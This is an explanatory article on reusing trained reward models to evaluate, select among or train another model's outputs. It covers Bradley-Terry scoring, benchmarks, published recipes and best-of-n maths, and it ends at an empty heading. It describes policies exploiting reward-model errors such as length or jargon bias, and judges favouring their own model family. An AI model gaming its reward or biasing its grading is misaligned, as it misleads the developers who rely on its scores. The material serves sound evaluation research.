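# Reusing a trained reward model to score, select or train the outputs of a different policy

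## What does a reward model learn, and how is it reused?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers train it on preference judgements, in which a person or another model compared two answers to the same prompt and picked one. Reward models became widely used through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF uses the reward model's scores to further train a language model, called the policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt.

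A reward model is fitted to judgements of outputs from particular language models, called its source policies. In the original form of RLHF, the source policy is the model being trained or a closely related one. Good reward models are free to download and new judgements are expensive, so developers now often apply an existing reward model to a target policy, a different language model whose outputs were not used to fit it. Whether the reward model's measured quality holds for the target policy depends on which of the reward model's properties the fitting procedure determines.

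### From preference pairs to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to collect preferences, which is to sample two answers per prompt from a policy that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and ask people which they prefer. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from two variants of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Such labels are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling of older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with each other.

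To build the reward model, engineers usually start from a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a single number. They then fit the network with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two outputs A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

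The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the annotator actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. After a vote for A, training widens the gap. At a gap of 2, A's chance of winning is 88% and the loss for that vote is 0.13. If a hundred annotators had compared the same pair and 73 had chosen A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99. The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that one output beats the other. Few pairs get a hundred votes, so in practice the size of the gap comes from patterns that many pairs share.

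### What the labels do not fix

Now add 10 to both scores. A has 11.5, B has 10.5, the gap is still 1, and neither the probability nor the loss has moved. The same holds for any number C(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the loss, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt and the term cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition, and Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only by such a term as equivalent. The data therefore determine only the differences in reward between outputs to the same prompt.

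In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three preference datasets with one public reward model. The rejected answers in the Arena Human Preference dataset averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of much shorter replies, averaged −4.23. Some of this 16-point gap may reflect real quality, but we can't tell how much from the preference labels, and the Amazon team warns against ranking the datasets by these scores.

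The free constant is also a problem when combining reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). To fix this, they add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

A second gap in the fit matters more for reuse. Suppose the training pairs for some kind of prompt contain only outputs like A and B, and a new policy answers with C, which resembles neither. The loss does not include r(x, C), so the network scores C by extrapolation, and two networks that fit the training pairs equally well can extrapolate differently.

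Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution. At the largest of the three sizes, mean accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of 16 samples from a policy. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different outputs more than half the time. Near-ties among the samples could account for that disagreement, but they would not explain why reward models from other seeds also gave the selected outputs clearly lower scores than the selecting model did.

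In Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward models scored a fluent answer with subtle errors well above an honest admission of ignorance on one question about US presidential elections. The researchers suggest this may be because they wrote both answers by hand, while the training pairs contained only model-generated text. Another possible explanation in the paper is that training did little to make the reward models penalise confident errors from any source, because the researchers did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking.

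### Evaluator, selector, training signal

Developers reuse reward models in three ways, and each puts different demands on the score.

A reward model can be used as an evaluator to compare finished language models. Each model answers the same prompts, and the one with the higher average score is rated better. A prompt-dependent shift C(x) doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same amount to both averages. But if the reward model scores one model's habits of length or formatting too highly, that error biases the comparison.

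A reward model used as a selector picks among several answers from one policy. The usual method is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking of outputs to the same prompt matters, mainly near the top, so a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 5.

Use as a training signal is the most demanding. In policy-gradient training, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO adjusts the policy so that highly scored outputs become more likely. The objective is to maximise, on average over the training prompts,

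E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of an output y sampled from the policy π. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from its starting point π_ref. For a single output, the penalty is λ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. With λ = 0.05, the penalty for an output that is now a hundred times as likely as at the start is 0.05 × ln 100, about 0.23 points of reward.

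Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy maximising this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). A prompt-only shift multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, so C(x) is harmless in training too. Doubling the gaps between scores, however, moves the best policy further from its starting point, even though the ranking of outputs stays the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to training speed, which depends on how widely the scores spread over the policy's own outputs. A measure of ranking does not capture that spread.

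Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty also keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, a function that reuse undermines. This works if the starting policy is also the source policy. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not address the mismatch when the annotated outputs came from elsewhere, which they say is generally the case. A target policy can produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on even before its first training step, and the penalty then keeps it close to those outputs.

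### How benchmarks grade a reward model

A developer choosing an existing reward model will probably look at a benchmark. The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model gives the preferred output the highest score. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, the first widely used test of this measure. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two separately and is correct if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. The main dataset has just under 3,000 items on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The difference between the two answers ranges from wide, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the early 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, to narrow, such as a correct program against the same program with a bug.

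*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which also appears under the title *RewardEval*, made the task harder. Most items now have one right answer among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains, and about 70% are unpublished questions from real users. The answers come from 20 models and from human writers.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
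|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language-model judges agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt and not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, and all must outscore every wrong one |

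The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. The reward model must score the right answers above the wrong ones, and the right answers' scores must be closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Reward models score roughly 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of the drop may come from the format alone. A reward model that ranks the better response above each of three alternatives 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

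Neither benchmark involves the policy that the developer plans to score or train. Razin and colleagues stress that policy-gradient training applies the reward model only to outputs sampled from the policy being trained, and that accuracy on other models' outputs can mislead when those outputs differ a lot from the policy's own. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicts best-of-n results well but the results of PPO training much less well.

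### Reuse in published recipes

Technical reports on open models show how common reuse has become. The most recent example is the Swiss model family Apertus 1.5, from October 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used a generative judge, a language model that grades answers in text, instead of a Bradley-Terry model. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on pairs of outputs labelled better and worse. The DPO loss contains no reward score, so they used the judge only to decide which outputs formed a pair.

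The team did this both offline and online. For the offline version, 24 models of widely different sizes answered the prompts, and a large Qwen model from Alibaba graded each answer from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt became the pair. For the online version, the Apertus policy in training wrote 8 or 12 answers per prompt, and a smaller Qwen model graded them on helpfulness alone.

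Offline DPO took an 8-billion-parameter Apertus checkpoint from 80.2 to 80.0 on the instruction-following test IFEval, while online DPO took the same checkpoint to 86.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the policy's own outputs. The two runs also used different judges, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, though in their checks the smaller judge did at least as well as the larger one on outside preference benchmarks. A judge from another model family was evidently good enough to improve Apertus, and it helped instruction following more when it graded Apertus's own outputs.

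Rufus-Air, from September 2026, reuses a public reward model in policy-gradient training. Its policy descends from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. The reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the series it belongs to, which consists of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Llama and Qwen3 and trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Chang and colleagues trained the policy against this reward model with GRPO. They left this stage until last of eight because they considered the reward the easiest to exploit. Win rates on Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge.

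In that project, the reward model separated chosen from rejected answers in HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, by 6.7 points on average, the widest margin of the three datasets. Yet when the team trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run used prompts from HH-RLHF, which had the narrowest margin (4.2 points). A wide margin on other models' stored answers therefore did not predict how the scores would behave on the policy's own answers. The team also gave up on prompts with complex constraints, which the reward model could not assess reliably. The reward model's RewardBench 2 scores hint at that weakness, averaging 78.4 overall but only 50.0 on precise instruction following.

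In the final run, Chang and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from over-long answers only when the raw score was positive. Whether an over-long answer is penalized therefore depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is set by the free constant that the preference labels do not determine.

The first Apertus release had used a reward model from the same family. In *Apertus* (2025), Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a stored set of answers, and the team then trained offline on those answers and their rewards. The report mentions the model's high rank on reward-model benchmarks, and the model later also topped the RewardBench 2 table with a score of 84.1. NVIDIA reused a reward model design across projects. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a large Qwen3 model to reason about two answers, grade each and rank them, on the view that generative reward models generalise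 better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind of judge for another policy.

### The older habit of refreshing

Early RLHF projects soon updated their reward models. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained the best policy they could, collected new comparisons on its outputs, mixed them with the old ones, and then trained new reward models and new policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks, because reward models became less reliable at high scores, where training data were thin, and a better policy produces outputs that fill that gap. Better answers were still harder to tell apart: the final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs from a best-of-n version of it, and 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies, although it had trained on all three kinds.

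To separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two runs that used the same amount of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from the initial model. The second used about 15,000 comparisons each of initial-model, best-of-n and RLHF outputs. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run. This is good evidence for including outputs from improved policies, but it comes from a single pair of runs and doesn't show the separate effects of the best-of-n and RLHF outputs.

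Meta followed a similar routine a year later. Its annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning the team collected preferences on the latest version of the chat model, because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on kinds of outputs it was not trained on. Figures in *Llama 2* are consistent with this, but Meta's annotators also followed different guidelines, which may explain part of the gap. The Open Assistant project's reward model reached 67.7% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data but 53.8%, close to guessing, on Meta's, where Meta's own helpfulness model reached 63.2%. Meta also kept public preference data from other sources in its training mixture after seeing no harm from it.

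Some recent recipes omit the cycle. The developers of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a large reasoning model, report in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) that they trained their generative judge on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before the policy's reinforcement learning began. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human judgements at any stage.

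## Can a reward model fairly compare the outputs of different models?

Comparing two language models by their average reward on the same prompts works well for telling strong models from weak ones. It is less reliable when the models are close in quality, because reward models have systematic biases that can favour one model's writing, including a slight bias towards text from the model they were built on. It is a poor test of progress when the same reward model was also used to train or steer one of the models being compared.

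### Which scores are comparable

Suppose that models P and Q answer two prompts and a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | P | Q | Q's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic question | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A request for a poem | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

Preference labels don't fix a zero point for each prompt's scores, so another reward model could fit the same labels equally well while adding 10 to both arithmetic scores. The averages would then be 9.0 for P and 9.25 for Q, and Q would still lead by 0.25. But if P had answered only the poem request and Q only the arithmetic question, P would win by 7.0 to 2.0 under the original scores and lose by 7.0 to 12.0 under the shifted ones. For the same reason, P's scores of 7.0 for the poem and 1.0 for arithmetic don't show that P is better at poetry than at arithmetic.

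Even when both models answer the same prompts, the comparison depends on how the scores are summarized. Q has the higher average here, but each model wins one prompt, so counting wins gives a tie. The average also uses the size of the gaps, which helps if the sizes are reliable but hurts if a few extreme scores come from answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, generated answers with Qwen3-8B and scored them with two public reward models. The average was 3.23 under one and −4.58 under the other. Each reward model has its own zero point and spread, so the lower average doesn't mean that the second model rated the answers as worse. To compare several reward models, researchers have to convert the scores to a unitless form, such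 as a ranking of the answers to each prompt.

### Do reward models favour their relatives?

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text from their own base model, the language model from which reward training started. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored them all with a large set of reward models. These reward models were based on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (an open family that the Allen Institute built on Llama). For each prompt, the researchers ranked the eight answers by each reward model's scores, then averaged the ranks over all prompts. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or from that model's close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did, and the difference was statistically significant.

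The eight models' answers were not equally good, and the researchers had no way to make them so. The test still works because every reward model scored the same answers. Llama-based reward models give Llama's answers an average rank of 2.0 (1 is best) and Tulu's a rank of 4.0, while Tulu-based reward models give them 2.4 and 3.5. Both groups rank Llama's answers higher, possibly because they are better. But the Tulu-based group places Tulu's answers half a rank higher than the Llama-based group does, and the quality of the answers can't explain that difference.

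This design can only detect a relative preference. Without human ratings of the answers, we can't tell whether the Tulu-based reward models overrate Tulu or the other reward models underrate it.

Training data could have produced the same pattern. Malik and colleagues had trained reward models on two preference collections, one from the Tulu project and one from Skywork, so they repeated the comparison within each. Reward models trained on the Tulu collection ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork collection did, which makes sense because the Tulu collection contains answers written by a Tulu model. But the effect of the base model remained within both collections. A reward model can therefore favour one model's answers because of the reward model's own starting weights, its training data, or both.

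Some of the lean may come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how reward models rank single words. Those built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, and those built on Google's Gemma towards words about communion, or connection with other people. The chat models and pretrained models they were built on showed the same difference. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) attributes more to reward training. It found that each base model had a distinct "fingerprint" of biases, but that training on preferences made the models more alike. The two findings are compatible if reward training shrinks inherited differences without removing them. Pretraining probably doesn't explain all of the lean, though, since Tulu and Llama's own chat models descend from the same pretrained model and the RewardBench 2 test still showed a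 difference between them.

Research on generative judges has looked at this question for longer, with mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than expected, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 judges, eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three showed no clear bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a large preference shared by the judges and no detectable bonus for a judge's own text. It also describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, in which judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever wrote it. That would explain how a judge could favour text from related models without recognising who wrote it, because related models tend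 to find the same text predictable.

A judge's bias towards its own model family can have only a small effect on a real leaderboard. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. A regression on 7,489 of their decisions, which adjusted for each judge's strictness and each tested model's overall quality, showed that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family. The adjusted ranking of the tested models was still consistent with the original.

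*CoEval* (2026) avoids the problem by excluding any judge from the same vendor as the model under test, though this made no difference to the results in its own data. When models from two vendors are compared, each is scored by a slightly different panel, which can skew the comparison because some judges are stricter than others. Excluding both vendors' judges for both models would prevent this. Developers could similarly choose reward models whose base model is unrelated to any of the models being compared.

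### Right about models, wrong about answers

The largest public test of reward models as evaluators is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024). It is built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The researchers sampled votes so that 20 well-known models appeared about equally often, removed duplicates, personal data and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs of answers. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages.

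PPE grades a reward model on these pairs with several metrics. Ranking accuracy compares the reward model's choices with the users' votes, leaving out ties. To measure ranking agreement, PPE counts how often each of the 20 models wins according to the reward model, ranks the models by those wins, and compares the order with the one from human votes. It reports the result as a Spearman correlation, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Other metrics measure how well the reward model reproduces the win rates between models and how much confidence its rankings deserve.

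Accuracy and ranking agreement can come apart:

| Scorer | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Ranking agreement | Accuracy where users chose the shorter answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 55.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 | 81.2 | 39.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 39.8 |
| Longer answer always wins | 59.8 | 33.5 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 54.5 |

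Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is the least accurate scorer in the test, worse even than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Yet its ranking of the 20 models almost exactly matches the human ranking, and is slightly closer to it than that of Athene-RM-70B, which is ten points more accurate.

This is probably because random errors cancel in an average and systematic errors don't. If people prefer model P to model Q in 60% of pairs, and a reward model agrees with each vote 57% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, it picks P in 0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 51.4% of pairs. P's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 1.4, but with enough pairs the order still comes out right. Each model in PPE appears in about 1,600 pairs. The length rule agrees with people fairly often because they often like longer answers, but its mistakes always favor the wordier model, so more data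 won't remove them.

PPE's confidence metrics fit this account. One of them, separability, is the share of model pairs that a scorer can separate with statistical confidence. On hard prompts it was 77% for Athene-RM-70B and 38% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, as one would expect if random errors had pushed the Skywork model's win rates towards 50%.

The last column of the table shows that some reward models also have the simple rule's length bias. On pairs where users chose the shorter answer, Starling-RM-34B and Eurus-RM-7B did worse than chance. A developer who used either to compare a terse model with a wordy one would partly be measuring length.

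High ranking agreement on PPE does not show that a scorer can separate two neighbouring checkpoints of one model, because PPE's 20 models vary widely, from Starling-LM-7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Agreement also depends on the kind of task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that rankings by language-model judges typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with human rankings, and that changing the judge often changed the order. Success as an evaluator also does not carry over to other uses. In PPE's training experiment, ranking agreement had almost no correlation with the quality of the policies trained.

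### Unfamiliar answers

A new language model may write in a way that was rare in the reward model's training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how unfamiliar text affects a reward model's accuracy. They measured the accuracy of one small reward model from the Open Assistant project on English posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured accuracy again.

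| Post | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar answers hurt the reward model's performance about three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. Calibration error, the average gap between the reward model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right, also rose when the summaries changed. When the researchers replaced, inserted or deleted random words instead, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence. The reward model was therefore most overconfident on text that was only somewhat unusual, which is probably the more common case when someone applies it to a new model's outputs.

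The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used one reward model on one task, and machine translation can blur the difference that made one summary better. It also changed both summaries in each pair, so it could not detect whether a reward model consistently scores one side too high or too low. That is a risk when comparing models, because often only one model's answers are unfamiliar to the reward model.

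LeVine and colleagues also tried to flag unfamiliar pairs automatically by computing −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂) from the two raw scores, a formula taken from image classification. Given one translated and one untranslated pair of summaries, this method would pick out the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The free constant in the scores may partly explain why it worked only moderately well, because adding 10 to both scores lowers the formula's result by 10.

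Later work has widened these tests. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models on six base models. To separate the effects of changes in wording from those of changes in subject, it tested them on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and separately on mathematics and code. *RMGAP* (2026) tests differences in style, which are closer to the differences between chat models. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers written in controlled styles, and its prompts call for different preferences. The best of 24 recent reward models chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, and found the best answer in a group only 49.3% of the time. A reward model that can't adjust to the style a prompt calls for will tend to favour whichever model writes in the style it scores highly by default.

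### Grading a policy with the reward model that shaped it

If a developer trains a policy to raise a reward model's score, a higher score afterwards shows that the optimisation worked but not that the answers improved, because the policy may have learned to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

Wang and colleagues show how far reward scores and GPT-4's ratings can diverge in a study of methods that steer a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. One such method, ARGS, takes the most probable next tokens at each step and adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each token's log probability. As the researchers raised that multiple for Qwen3-8B, the average reward went up, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers as good as or better than unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward that any one step could earn lowered the reward scores but improved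 GPT-4's ratings at the stronger settings. If GPT-4's judgement is right, the reward model used for steering would have ranked the capped and uncapped versions in the wrong order.

The paper's own contribution is a way of reshaping the reward, which pushes scores above a threshold towards a fixed maximum and scores below it towards zero. Its main results use the steering reward model as the grader, so the researchers added two outside checks. GPT-4 rated the reshaped version better than or equal to ordinary steering in about 67% of comparisons. The other check was a cross-reward-model evaluation, in which one reward model steers and a different one grades:

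| Steering reward model | Grading reward model | Ordinary steering | With reshaping | Gain | Disagreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 | not reported |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 | 0.31 | 31.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 | 0.06 | 40.3% |

The gain persisted each time the grader changed, which is better evidence than the original scores. To explain why the size of the gain varied, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts and compared how the reward models ranked them. The gain was smaller where the two reward models disagreed more. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of answer pairs and chose the same best answer for 19.7% of prompts, while UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama disagreed on 31.0% of answer pairs and chose the same best answer for 35.7% of prompts.

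Steering towards one reward model's preferences plausibly helps less under a grader with different preferences, but this is weak evidence for it. Only two combinations have both numbers, and they used different steering methods. The gains are also in different units, so 0.06 on UltraRM-13B's scale may be a larger or smaller improvement than 0.31 on Skywork-Llama's. Counting how often each grader scored the reshaped answer above the ordinary one would have made the two gains easier to compare.

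Two unrelated random orderings would disagree on 50% of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 40.3% is closer to chance than to full agreement. A result based on one reward model's scores could look quite different under another.

### Gold rewards in research

Researchers often use a reward model as the definition of quality. In a typical experiment, a large "gold" reward model replaces human annotators and labels pairs of answers. The researchers fit a smaller reward model to those labels, optimise a policy against the smaller model, and check with the gold model whether the policy improved. This is less circular than grading a policy with its own training signal, because the policy never trains directly on the gold score.

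The drawback is that the experiment treats the gold model's errors as correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, structure, jargon or vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those on jargon and vagueness. If a gold model and the smaller reward model both overrate jargon, a policy that learns to use more of it will seem to improve on both, and the experiment will underestimate how much the optimisation has gone wrong. Cross-reward-model evaluation has the same limitation, since a second reward model can only expose errors it doesn't share.

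Experiments can also understate the problems an imperfect reward model causes. In one robustness test, Wang and colleagues treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and steered with a copy whose scores had random noise added. Their reshaped method scored 3.31 with noise and 3.33 without. This is good evidence that the method resists random error, but random noise doesn't imitate a consistent bias, which PPE's length rule shows is a different problem.

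The main argument for gold rewards is that they cost less than human ratings. When Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare policies trained with different reward models, they could afford to test only nine reward models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days, but the resulting ratings still had margins of about ten points either way, too wide to separate many of the policies. A gold model can score every checkpoint of every run by the same standard. Researchers can therefore change one factor at a time, such as the size of the smaller reward model or the amount of preference data, and find the point at which the smaller model's score diverges from the gold score. These experiments can show how optimising against an imperfect copy of the gold model affects the gold score, but researchers would need human raters to check whether people notice a decline at the same point.

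Researchers still accept this trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses gold ratings to study creative writing, which has no answer key. It compares judges of several sizes and lengths of training as they guide policies of different sizes. Collecting human votes for every combination would be very expensive, but the paper's findings about which judges train policies best depend on how closely the gold ratings match what readers value in a story.

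## Can a reward model pick the best of several answers from another model?

A reward model can usually improve another model's answers by picking among them, and its benchmark score is a fairly good guide to how well it will pick. How much it helps depends on the other model's mistakes. If that model occasionally writes wrong answers that the reward model scores above right ones, drawing more samples will eventually make the selected answers worse.

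Picking among one model's answers avoids a problem that arises when a reward model compares different models. The candidates all come from the same policy (the generator), so a general bias for or against its style affects them about equally. A bias that favors some of its answers over others, such as overrating long answers, still distorts the selection.

### Best-of-n step by step

Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt from the generator. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the scores are 0.2, 1.4, 1.3 and −0.5, it returns the second answer. The generator's weights stay the same. Each prompt requires n generations and n scorings.

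If a reward model ranks all possible answers to a prompt in order of true quality, the one it scores highest among n sampled answers is the best of them. Drawing another sample can't hurt, because it replaces the current pick only if it is better. This is true whichever model generates the answers. The spacing of the scores doesn't affect the choice, although it does matter in policy-gradient training.

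Even a perfect ranking can't select an answer the generator didn't write. If one in a thousand of its answers is right, a batch of 16 will contain a right answer less than 2% of the time.

### What the KL figure measures

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's ordinary ones. The usual figure, with natural logarithms, is

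KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a fresh sample from the generator scores below a given answer to the same prompt. If that answer is sampled, the other n − 1 samples all score lower with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be the one selected, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

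Picking the best of n answers shifts the outputs away from the generator's ordinary behaviour by a distance of 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 2.50 for n = 32 and 8.01 for n = 8,192. The shift therefore stays fairly small unless n is enormous. Frick and colleagues note that picking from 32 samples shifts the outputs about as far as PPO training does. Studies of overoptimisation often plot quality against this distance.

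The formula doesn't depend on the reward model. It gives the same KL for a perfect scorer, a rule that picks the longest answer, and a scorer that assigns each answer a fixed random number, so the KL doesn't measure whether the selected answers are better.

The formula also assumes that no two samples tie, so when a generator often repeats itself, it gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. For example, if a generator writes just two different answers, the right one 40% of the time, the KL divergence would be log(1/0.4), or 0.92, even if selection always returned the right answer. That is half of what the formula gives for n = 16.

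### One reward model, two generators

Generator A answers correctly 40% of the time and gives a plainly wrong answer the other 60%. The reward model scores every correct answer above every plainly wrong one, so best-of-n fails only if all n answers are wrong, and it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

Generator B also writes right answers 40% of the time. Another 50% of its answers are plainly wrong, and the remaining 10% are wrong but the same reward model scores them above the right ones, perhaps because they are fluent and confident. Best-of-n now succeeds only if the batch contains at least one right answer and none of these high-scoring wrong answers. The chance of no high-scoring wrong answers is 0.9ⁿ, which includes the 0.5ⁿ chance that all n answers are plainly wrong, so the probability of success is 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

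| Samples (n) | Success with A (%) | Success with B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 78 | 60 |
| 4 | 87 | 59 |
| 8 | 98 | 43 |
| 16 | over 99.9 | 19 |

Generators A and B have the same success rate with one sample. When the reward model picks from 16 samples, A succeeds almost every time, but B succeeds less than half as often as it did with one sample, because 81% of its batches contain a trap.

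Ranking accuracy is only a weak indicator of this problem. On pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the reward model is 100% accurate for A and 83% accurate for B, since 50 of every 60 wrong answers from B score below the right ones. In this example, the highest scores always belong to wrong answers. An accuracy of 83% would be good enough if the errors were random. If right answers scored higher on average and all scores had the same bell-shaped noise, B's success rate would reach about 89% at n = 16 with the same 83% accuracy, because most of the highest scores would belong to right answers.

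### When best-of-n is optimal

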